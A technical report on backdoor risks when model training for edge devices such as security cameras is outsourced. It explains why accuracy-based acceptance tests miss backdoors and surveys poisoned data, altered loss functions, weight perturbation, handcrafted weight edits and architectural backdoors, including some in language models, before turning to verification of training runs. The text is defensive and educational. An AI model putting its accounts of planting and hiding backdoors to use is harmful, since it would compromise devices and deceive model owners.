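# Security risks of outsourced model training for edge AI

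## Outsourced training for edge devices and what an accuracy test shows

In outsourced training, one organisation (the owner) orders a machine-learning model, and another (the trainer) runs the training and delivers the result. The owner then accepts the model and puts it on devices. Owners outsource for ordinary commercial reasons. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes training runs that take weeks on many processors, more computing power than most businesses have. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, adds that many developers lack the expertise.

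The trainer returns a file of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A malicious trainer can therefore plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when some condition holds and behave normally otherwise. The input pattern that activates the backdoor is called the trigger.

Using models trained by others is common. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% said they take third-party models and train them further on their own data, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. These figures cover ready-made models as well as commissioned ones, so they measure the use of third-party models in general rather than outsourced training alone.

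An edge device, such as a phone, camera, car or sensor, runs a model itself instead of sending its data to a server, and it has little memory, power and computing capacity. For example, a firm might make a battery-powered security camera that sorts images into ten classes (person, car, dog, empty scene and so on) and raises an alarm when it detects a person. The camera's chip runs only 8-bit models. The firm has photographs and engineers but no training cluster, so it hires a contractor to train the classifier.

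### From the order to the installed camera

The owner first chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the operations they perform. The chip limits this choice. Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU*, the documentation for a low-power Google chip for edge devices, lists the operations the chip can execute and requires every tensor size to be constant when the model is compiled.

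An architecture cannot be used until it has weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. ResNet-152, a widely used image network, has about 60 million. After multiplying, a layer adds constants called biases and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The results are the layer's activations, $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, which become the next layer's inputs. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. At this stage, an outsider can influence the weights only if the owner plans to start from a network that someone else has already trained, since that network comes with its author's weights.

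The data comes next and consists of photographs, each with a correct label. The owner sends most of them to the trainer and keeps the rest. Anyone who takes, labels or stores the photographs can influence the trained weights without changing them directly.

Training sets the network's weights. The trainer's software runs a small batch of photographs through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the labels. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. A training run repeats this step many times, and the trainer holds the weights throughout. According to Berghoff and colleagues, someone with access to this stage can add poisoned pictures, change settings such as the size of the steps, or overwrite the weights. Tampering in any of these ways still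 produces the same kind of file as an honest run.

The file then goes to the owner, and anyone who can write to the storage or the connection can replace it. They don't need the training photographs, because they can insert a backdoor by retraining the finished model on specially made data.

What arrives is usually the full-precision model, with 32 bits per weight. The camera's chip can't use it, so someone has to quantize it, which means replacing each number by the nearest of a small set of evenly spaced values. Google's *Post-training quantization* gives the rule for 8 bits:

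$$\text{real value} = (\text{integer} - \text{zero point}) \times \text{scale}$$

For weights, the zero point is 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the scale is 0.635/127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 25, which the chip treats as 0.125. Rounding changes no weight in that layer by more than 0.0025. The file shrinks to a quarter of its size (for ResNet-152, from about 240 megabytes to 60). Activations also need scales, which depend on the input pictures, so the converter runs about 100 to 500 sample photographs through the model to measure how large the activations get.

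Whoever runs the converter can change the weights during conversion, and whoever supplies the sample photographs can shift the scales. Often the owner does both. But Coral recommends quantization-aware training instead, which simulates the 8-bit values during training, so the trainer has to do it. An owner who follows that advice for better accuracy also gives the trainer control over the 8-bit version.

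A compiler then translates the quantized model into a form the chip can run, and the owner's factory or update server copies the result to every camera. Anyone who runs the compiler, the server or the factory line can replace the file, as can someone who steals a camera. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* says more generally that tampering can happen during creation, distribution, deployment or use.

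### Three attackers

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes attackers by what they know and what they can alter: training data, labels, model parameters, source code, or inputs at run time. Three cases matter for the camera.

| Attacker | Knows | Controls | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest trainer | Architecture, training data, settings, every version of the weights | Data, labels, code, weights, and the records of the run | The owner's private test pictures |
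| Intruder or insider in the trainer's systems | Whatever the stolen or misused account can read, at most the same | Whatever that account can write, perhaps only for a short time | The test pictures, and any records out of the account's reach |
| Someone who can only alter data | The pictures he supplies, perhaps the task and the architecture | Some of the pictures, perhaps their labels | Training code, weights, a view of the result |

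In the worst case, an intruder has as much power over the weights as a dishonest trainer, but an honest trainer will help the owner deal with an intruder. It can keep logs, sign files, vet its staff and compare a delivered model with its backups. When the trainer is the attacker, the owner can't trust its logs without checking them.

Grosse and colleagues' evidence suggests that an attacker who has access only to the training data is less realistic than the research literature implies. In their sample, 71.6% said that outsiders have no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data is public. The latter share fell to 4.7% when outsiders also had to be able to submit inputs to the finished model. Yet of the 32 papers on backdoors that they compared with practice, 20 assumed an attacker who alters between 10% and 30% of the training set. They also note that some firms whose training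 data is closed to outsiders collect much of it from public sources, where an attacker can alter it.

This criticism hardly applies to a dishonest trainer, who has the whole training set. Gu and colleagues let their attacker change the training procedure in any way, but a trainer may not need that much freedom. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes one scenario in which the victim has clean data and a chosen architecture but too little computing power. The attacker who trains the model for him adds the trigger to a fraction of the pictures, relabels them with the class he wants, and otherwise trains in the standard way.

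An attacker who plants a backdoor must also present the trigger to the model later. NIST counts this control over inputs at run time as a separate capability. Presenting the trigger is difficult in many business systems, but if the model runs on a camera on an outside wall, the attacker only has to walk up to it with the right sticker on a jacket.

### Accept if accurate enough

Gu and colleagues put the transaction into a form that later work still uses. The owner sends the trainer a description of the network $F$ and a training set $D_{train}$. The trainer returns weights $\Theta'$. The owner, who doesn't fully trust the trainer, measures accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on a private validation set $D_{valid}$ and accepts the model if

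$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*.$$

The threshold $a^*$ can come from the owner's knowledge of the task, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from the contract. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same rule eight years later, with the user approving the classifier only if its accuracy on held-out data exceeds a threshold. An acceptance test is the set of checks that an owner runs on the delivered model before using it, and this rule is its simplest form.

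The attacker has two aims. He wants the weights to satisfy the inequality, although he never sees $D_{valid}$. He also wants the model to classify any input that carries the trigger differently from an honestly trained model, either as a particular class (for example, a person as an empty scene) or as any wrong class.

Two figures measure the attacker's success. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The owner's test estimates only clean accuracy, because estimating the attack success rate requires pictures containing the trigger, and the owner doesn't know what the trigger is. A model with 95% clean accuracy can also have a 99% attack success rate.

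### What 10,000 test pictures can show

Suppose the owner has kept back 10,000 photographs, a generous number for a small firm, and the delivered model gets 95% of them right. If the photographs are a random sample of what cameras see, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, about ±0.43 points, so the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures in general lies somewhere between 94.57% and 95.43%.

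A backdoor that lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points would add 20 mistakes to the 500 expected from an honest model with a true accuracy of 95% on 10,000 pictures. This loss is on the high side for an easy task. In the digit-recognition experiments of Gu and colleagues, attacks with a single target class reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.17 points. If the owner sets $a^*$ at 94.5%, the honest model passes about 99 times in 100, and the backdoored one, at 94.8%, about 91 times. Raising the threshold to 95% would stop the backdoored model four times in five, but it would also reject about half of all honest models. Adding pictures narrows the interval slowly, and reaching ±0.2 points takes about 46,000 of them, all correctly labelled.

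An accuracy test can show the owner that the model scores 94.8%, but not that an honest run would have scored 95%. The owner outsourced training to avoid doing it in-house, and training one model for comparison would reveal little anyway, because honest runs also differ in accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. On the 10,000 test pictures, the runs averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so a loss of 0.2 points looks like an ordinary difference between seeds.

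Jordan also found that almost none of this spread reflects real differences in quality, because runs that did well on one half of the test pictures did no better than average on the other half. A slightly low score is therefore no evidence of tampering, and the owner can't blame the trainer for it. But the same random variation can also mask a real loss of 0.2 points.

Converting a model to 8 bits also affects its accuracy. TensorFlow (2019) reported that MobileNet v1, a small image network, lost 1% accuracy when converted with its new integer tool. An owner who expects a drop of that size after quantization won't be alarmed by a drop of 0.2%.

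An attacker who degrades only the class "person" barely changes the overall accuracy, which is why Berghoff and colleagues want owners to choose their test metrics with care. Reporting accuracy for each class takes no extra testing and makes such a loss somewhat easier to detect, though with 1,000 test pictures per class, the confidence interval for a single class is about ±1.35 points.

All of this concerns small losses. Suppose the owner looks instead for one grave failure, a person labelled as an empty scene, and finds not a single case in 10,000 ordinary pictures. If the true rate of the failure is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. So the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure occurs on at most 0.03% of ordinary pictures. (A camera that classifies one picture a minute could still produce three a week.)

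The bound applies only to pictures that arise in the same way as the test pictures, not to pictures that an attacker composes, so the attack success rate could be 100% whatever the accuracy test shows. If one ordinary photograph in a million contains the trigger, the chance that the test set includes even one is about 1%, and the owner would see it, at most, as one more mistake among 500. The owner also can't test every possible picture, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 1,204,224 bits, which allows $2^{1204224}$ different pictures.

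### What is different at the edge

Accuracy tests have the same limits for a firm that runs its classifier on a server, but that firm can at least test the exact model it will use. The camera maker tests the full-precision file and ships an 8-bit one, in which nearly every weight is slightly different. Some attackers exploit this difference with backdoors that stay inactive until the model is quantized. A change of hardware can also trigger a backdoor, even without quantization. Different chips round sums in slightly different ways, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who exploits this so that the model misclassifies selected inputs only on the victim's production hardware. An engineer who examines the same inputs on a development machine finds nothing wrong. Google advises developers to check the accuracy of the quantized model, which is sound advice, but this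 check has the same limits as the first accuracy test.

The acceptance test should also cover battery life, because a trainer can make a model use extra energy on every picture while its answers stay correct, which an accuracy test won't detect.

Cameras are hard to monitor once they are installed. A server operator can log every input, or run several independently trained models side by side and raise an alarm when they disagree, which Berghoff and colleagues suggest for safety-critical systems. Running a second model on the camera takes more memory and more energy per picture. Smaller devices have even less capacity. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) considers a microcontroller with a single core and a low-cost protected area. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, but the owner of an outdoor camera has to expect that attackers can physically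 reach it.

Mistakes are also harder to fix. Microsoft points out that devices that work offline can't rely on the cloud for live detection, updates or revocation. On a chip like Coral's, the owner also can't patch a few bad weights in place. According to Coral's *Frequently asked questions*, only the final layer of a compiled model can be retrained, so fixing an earlier layer means compiling a new model and installing it on every camera. Until then, every unit sold has the same weights and is vulnerable to the same trigger.

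## How a trainer plants a backdoor without losing accuracy

When the owner specifies the architecture, the trainer has to plant the backdoor in the weights alone, because the owner would notice any extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore rule out the most obvious design, which adds a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to replace the original network's output whenever the trigger is detected. The trainer can instead alter the training data or the training code, or change the weights after training. If the owner also lets the trainer choose the architecture, the trainer can plant a backdoor that survives even when the owner discards all the trainer's weights.

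### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning requires the least access. The attacker adds pictures that carry the trigger and a false label, and ordinary training does the rest.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Without the backdoor, it reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every ordinary picture. They copied randomly chosen training pictures, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels and trained the network on the enlarged set.

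In one version of the attack, the network had to label triggered pictures of one digit as another specific digit. With a single-pixel trigger, this worked at least 99.91% of the time for each of the 90 possible digit pairs. In another version, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next one up. It made slightly fewer mistakes on clean pictures than an honestly trained network (0.48% against 0.50%) and gave the attacker's answer on 99.44% of triggered pictures. The attack still worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. In some runs, the attacker also had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge, which a trainer can do but someone who only supplies pictures can't.

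The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a larger network that finds signs in a picture and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The attack was meant to make the network classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
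|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three models would pass validation. Average accuracy supports this for the square and flower models, but the bomb model loses 2.9 points overall and 12 points on speed-limit signs. An owner who measured accuracy for each class and knew roughly what a model without a backdoor would score could have caught it. The same check could have caught a variant trained to assign a random wrong class to any sign with the trigger. Its accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%, but its accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 90.0% to 86.4%. These early attacks were not perfectly disguised, but a trainer can always train several models and deliver the one that looks best.

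They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is a single photograph, but it shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign.

The backdoor also partly survived when the model was retrained for a new task. In the test, a user downloads the US model, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the fully connected ones from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, 2.2 points better than one derived from a backdoor-free US model. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the backdoor-free network. In a further test, Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger before handing over the US model. At 20 times the original strength, triggered accuracy fell to 45.1%,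 about 25 points below the backdoor-free network. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches this strengthened version, whose accuracy on clean signs was 4.4 points lower than the backdoor-free network's.

Attackers now aim to poison much less than 10% of the training set. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) uses a default of 0.01%, or five of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Such a low rate matters mainly for an outsider who can slip a few pictures into the data, because a dishonest trainer can poison as many as he likes if the owner never sees the training data.

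### Control of the loss

A trainer who controls the code can leave the stored data untouched and change what the training run minimises. Write $F_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ for the loss on one picture, $x$ for an ordinary picture with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same picture with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the attacker's chosen answer. The combined objective is

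$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_\theta(x),\, y)\big]}_{\text{ordinary loss}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_\theta(T(x)),\, y_t)\big]}_{\text{loss on triggered pictures}}.$$

The ordinary loss keeps clean accuracy high, so the model passes the acceptance test. The second term installs the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the ordinary loss. Data poisoning minimises the same objective indirectly. If a tenth of the training set is poisoned, there is one triggered picture for every nine ordinary ones, so $\lambda$ is about 0.11. An attacker who controls the training code can set $\lambda$ directly and change it during the run.

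*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attacker who can alter only the code that computes the loss and never sees the training data or the finished weights. The altered code makes copies of the training images with the trigger added, computes their loss and adds it to the ordinary loss. Since the attacker can't tune $\lambda$ by hand, the code calculates suitable coefficients during training. The attacker can also add a loss term that penalises features a particular detection method would flag. An intruder who changes a shared software library could therefore backdoor an honest trainer's models without further access.

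The hidden task doesn't have to resemble the one the owner ordered. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, mentions a model that counts the faces in a photograph and covertly recognises particular people. The trigger can also be a feature that already occurs in some unaltered pictures. The attacker then doesn't have to add anything to the scene, but a few of the owner's test pictures are more likely to contain the trigger.

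### Why both losses can be small at once

The two terms conflict very little if triggered pictures differ from ordinary ones in some respect that the ordinary task never uses. The network can then learn to answer "person" for a picture and "empty scene" for almost the same picture with the trigger added.

The digit experiment is the simplest case. The corner pixel is zero in every ordinary picture, so any weight that multiplies it contributes nothing. The attacker can set that weight to any value without changing the model's answers on ordinary pictures, and the weight affects the output only when he lights up the pixel.

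Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this into a theory. Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$. Suppose that ordinary inputs have no component in some direction $\eta$, so that $\eta \cdot x = 0$ for all of them. The attacker replaces $w$ by $w' = w + c\,\eta$ and uses $\eta$ as his trigger. Then

$$w' \cdot x = w \cdot x, \qquad w' \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta + c\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2.$$

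The first equation means that clean accuracy and clean loss don't change. In the second, the attacker makes $c$ large enough for the last term to outweigh the others, so the model assigns every triggered input to the attacker's chosen class.

"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" defines memorization capacity for classifiers in general. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which some classifier of the given type can assign any combination of labels, while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. A backdoor is impossible when this capacity is zero, and the paper shows that this is the case for some natural problems. If the input has many more dimensions than the data uses, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger with high probability, even if the attacker doesn't know what the data looks like. The number of poisoned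 examples the attacker needs depends on the type of classifier and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data, so their share of a large training set can be tiny.

These proofs cover two-class problems and a learner that simply minimises its training error. One of the theorems also shows that a learner restricted to classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin can't fit a sufficiently poisoned set perfectly, so a training loss that stays above zero can be a sign of poisoning. This is little help to an owner who outsources training, because the trainer chooses the learner and reports the loss.

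Deep networks are more complicated than $w \cdot x$, but Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. In the digit network, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present, while the other neurons behaved as usual.

### Do small models have room for a backdoor?

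Edge devices run small networks, which ought to have less capacity to spare. In recent experiments, they still had enough.

MobileNetV2 is an image network designed for phones. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports what happened when attackers used a method adapted to lossy compression, the kind that JPEG uses:

| Data | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
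|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.74% | 92.19% | 99.94% |
| German traffic signs | 98.92% | 98.16% | 99.25% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.27% | 76.28% | 99.98% |

Three older attacks succeeded only 10% to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the same network. An attack that works in the laboratory can therefore fail under conditions its designer didn't plan for, but planning for them can bring the success rate close to 100%. The 1.55-point accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is well above the ordinary variation between training runs that Jordan measured, but only an owner with honestly trained models for comparison would notice it.

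Newer compact models can also be backdoored. *BadViM* (2025) covers ViM-Tiny and VMamba-Tiny, small image models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, and reports high attack success with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. Even crude triggers work. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a plain white square in the corner of the image had a 97.0% success rate on VGG16, an older image network, with clean accuracy of about 85%.

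The same paper reports high success rates for an ordinary backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Small size may help a little, since experiments described in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned instructions in their training data, perhaps because they follow instructions better. But in those experiments the backdoor also worked on more than ten tasks that the poisoned models had not been trained on.

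### Small changes to a finished model

An attacker can also start from a model that someone else trained honestly. He may want to stay close to the original so that his version looks like the same model, perhaps with a few rounding errors. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, therefore put a limit on how far each weight may move:

$$|\theta'_i - \theta_i| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every weight } i.$$

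Here $\theta_i$ is the original weight and $\theta'_i$ is the altered one. The attacker minimises a version of the combined objective in which the ordinary term rewards agreement with the original model's answers instead of the correct labels. After each training step, the attacker moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the edge of that range. In the experiments, the attacker has the original training data.

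The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNets, a common family of image networks, of different depths. The trigger was a black 5-by-5-pixel patch, and the backdoor was meant to make the network classify every picture with that patch as a dog. Each cell below gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

| Largest change allowed per weight | ResNet-20 (20 layers) | ResNet-56 (56 layers) |
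|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.48% / not applicable | 93.27% / not applicable |
| 0.002 | 86.82% / 18.11% | 89.34% / 75.39% |
| 0.005 | 87.27% / 90.62% | 91.95% / 99.92% |
| 0.01 | 89.76% / 99.78% | 92.23% / 99.99% |
| No limit | 90.21% / 99.98% | 92.89% / 99.99% |

An attacker can plant a nearly perfect backdoor even when changes to the weights are limited to 0.01. A tighter limit keeps the weights closer to the original but lowers clean accuracy. Similar weights and high clean accuracy both help hide the backdoor, so the attacker has to trade one against the other. The deeper network is easier to attack at the tightest limit, which again suggests that having more weights leaves more room for a backdoor.

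How small these changes are depends on the measure. In ResNet-20 at a limit of 0.01, the largest change is 0.46% of the largest weight, but the changes across all weights add up to 9.19% of the weights' total size. Garg and colleagues argue that the rounding in quantization can hide such changes. Rounding moves a weight by up to 0.0025 in the camera layer used as an example earlier. A backdoor limited to 0.002 would stay within that range, but in ResNet-20 it succeeded only 18% of the time.

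The limit $\epsilon$ on changes to the model does not help a dishonest trainer, because the owner has no original to compare with. It helps an intruder who swaps the file in storage, or someone who republishes a well-known model with a backdoor added. The owner can easily detect either attack by checking the file against a checksum of the original, obtained from the honest trainer by a separate route. The checksum will not match if the file has changed at all, however small $\epsilon$ is.

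### Editing the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a trained network by editing its weights directly, without further training. The attacker picks neurons that contribute little to the network's ordinary answers but respond differently when the trigger is present, then adjusts weights so that these neurons form a path from the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The path stays almost inactive on ordinary images, and the architecture does not change.

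Tests of the attack covered four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces) and four network architectures. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every test, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks lost at most one point. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 sample images, and the attack took a few minutes on simple networks and about an hour on the face recognition network.

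An owner who checks every training picture and label won't find a handcrafted backdoor, because the attacker puts it directly into the weights. Searching the weights for unusual values doesn't help much either, since the attacker keeps his changes within the normal range. Hong and colleagues compare the owner to a customer who receives a compiled program and hopes that some tool will find any backdoor in it. They don't believe such a tool can exist for neural networks, and suggest that trainers instead prove they ran the prescribed training.

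*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also inserts backdoors directly into the weights. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. The attack was weaker on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. It succeeded 70.8% of the time on the transformer and 75.0% on a convolutional network, which is still enough for an attacker who can try again. Language models can be edited directly too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares several attacks, including BadEdit, which writes a backdoor into a language model's weights.

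Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning (further training on clean data) removes a handcrafted backdoor. Hong and colleagues, who designed their backdoors to resist fine-tuning, found that five epochs (passes through the data) reduced the backdoors' success rate by at most about 11%, compared with 16% for backdoors made by poisoning. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, who mainly studied backdoors in the architecture, found that handcrafted backdoors disappeared after one epoch.

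The two tests differed in that Hong and colleagues continued training on the original task, while the second group moved from German traffic signs to Belgian ones, which changes the weights more. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the second group's handcrafted models also started with lower clean accuracy, 77.0% against 81.4% for an honestly trained model. An owner shouldn't count on a few epochs of fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, especially since a trainer who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model.

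### A backdoor in the architecture

The backdoors described so far are in the weights, so an owner who discards the weights removes them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor in the structure of the network instead. An added connection carries the input picture directly to a late layer, through a fixed calculation that detects the trigger. The calculation adds almost nothing to that layer unless the trigger is present, in which case it adds values large enough to overwhelm those computed by the rest of the network. The detector has no trainable weights, so training can't remove it.

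This attack was compared with data poisoning and handcrafting in three settings. Each of the three attacks was meant to make the model produce any wrong output when the input contained the trigger, a tiny checkerboard.

In the first setting, the owner uses the model as delivered, as the camera maker does. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models on CIFAR-10 and kept the best, as a real attacker could. The architectural backdoor left clean accuracy at 80.2%, against 81.4% for a model without a backdoor, and cut accuracy on triggered pictures to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Poisoning worked equally well, with 81.2% accuracy on clean pictures and 10.1% on triggered ones. So a trainer whose model goes straight into the product has no particular reason to change the architecture.

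In the second setting, the owner fine-tunes the model on new data. The attacker supplies a classifier for German traffic signs, and the owner adapts it to Belgian signs using a much smaller set of pictures. Fine-tuning gradually weakened the poisoned backdoor and immediately removed the handcrafted one, but the architectural backdoor kept working throughout the fine-tuning.

In the third setting, the owner keeps only the architecture and trains it from scratch on his own data. The experiment used a face recognition task with twelve celebrities. Retraining removed the backdoors planted by poisoning and handcrafting, as expected. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance when the trigger was present, and in the example given, the network classified every triggered face as Will Smith.

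Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after all weights had been reset and retrained on clean pictures, while a poisoned backdoor fell below 2%. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built architectural backdoors that can also leak or alter other users' results when a server processes several users' requests together. This attack doesn't affect a camera that handles one picture at a time.

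The design of Bober-Irizar and colleagues has weaknesses that help the owner. It couldn't steer the model toward a class of the attacker's choice because it treated all classes alike, though they expect that a less symmetrical structure could. It also needs a direct path from input to output with no trainable weights, which is unusual and visible to anyone who compares the network with a clean plan. When they searched for backdoored architectures automatically, the resulting backdoors were too weak to matter and vanished within a few epochs of training.

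Reading the code is a poor substitute for having a clean plan. In the user study in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 people compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process pictures and text. Before they were warned that there might be a backdoor, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred that of the other. After the warning, one person found the backdoor in one of the two models, and several others suspected normal parts. Fourteen people is a small sample, but the result gives no reason to rely on a careful engineer to find a backdoor by reading the code.

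It is unclear how common such backdoors are in practice. Childress and colleagues report that an automated scanner has flagged suspicious structures in models on Hugging Face, a public repository, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered.

### Who should specify the architecture and the code

The owner should specify the architecture himself, keep a copy of the definition, and build the network from that copy. He should accept only the weights from the trainer, and their names and dimensions must match the definition exactly. Any weights in a branch the trainer added will have no match. A program can make this comparison in seconds, so nobody has to recognise malicious code by eye.

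Many owners outsource because they lack expertise, but they can still supply the architecture themselves by taking a standard one from a source that the trainer doesn't control and checking that it is authentic. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that even well-known networks such as ResNet circulate in several slightly different versions. The drawback of a standard architecture is that a good contractor might find a design that suits the chip better. An owner who wants a custom design should have it reviewed before training starts and then fix it in the contract. Designs produced by automated search deserve extra suspicion, since they are often so irregular that an added connection doesn't stand out.

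A customer who outsources training should also convert and compile the model themselves. The ImpNet paper describes an attack in which the compiler inserts the backdoor, so a clean model definition and clean weights don't protect the customer if the attacker's software combines them.

The owner should also supply the training code, including the loss, and fix the versions of the libraries it uses. If the trainer is honest, this protects against an attacker who has tampered with the trainer's usual code. A dishonest trainer can still run different code and return weights of the right shape, so the owner needs evidence about the training run itself to detect the switch.

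The table lists what each method requires and what the owner can do about it. The entry on fine-tuning after an attack on the loss is inferred from the poisoning results, since both methods train the weights toward the same objective. The entry on small changes to a finished model follows Hong and colleagues, who expect fine-tuning or random noise to remove those changes.

| Method | What the attacker must control | What the owner would see | Does fine-tuning remove it? | Does retraining from scratch remove it? |
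|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Some training pictures and their labels | Normal overall accuracy, perhaps a weak class; false labels if he inspects the data | Weakens it, often slowly | Yes, with clean data |
| Altered loss | The code that computes the loss | Normal accuracy and clean stored data; the change if he inspects the code that really ran | Probably weakens it | Yes, with clean code |
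| Small changes to a finished model | The weights file and, in the 2020 experiments, the training data | A loss of about 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01; a checksum that doesn't match the original | Probably | Yes |
| Weights edited by hand | The weights file and a few sample pictures | A loss of up to about 3 points; clean data and code | Disputed | Yes |
| Backdoor in the architecture | The definition of the network | Near-normal accuracy; an extra connection if he compares the network with a clean definition | No | No, unless he also replaces the architecture |

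## Checking that the training run was the one ordered

To show that it used the owner's data and code, the trainer has to collect evidence during the training run. So the owner must choose a method of checking before training starts and write it into the contract.

Every method of checking requires an exact definition of the honest run. The result depends on the initial weights, the data, the order in which images enter the batches, the random seeds, the code, and settings such as the step size. If the owner leaves any of these unspecified, a dishonest trainer can choose it to suit the attack. An attacker can even hide a backdoor in the choice of random numbers.

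The owner and trainer use commitments to fix the data and weights. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of a file that a party publishes in advance, so that others can detect if the file is later replaced. A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of many files into a single value. The trainer publishes that value and can later hand over one file with proof that it was in the original set.

The owner can then check the run in four ways. He can retrain the whole model and compare the results. He can replay a sample of the run by recomputing selected training steps from recorded weights and data. He can demand a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the weights follow from the agreed calculation and reveals nothing else. Or he can require attested hardware, which signs a statement about the software it is running.

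| Choice | What the trainer must keep or supply | Cost on top of training | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
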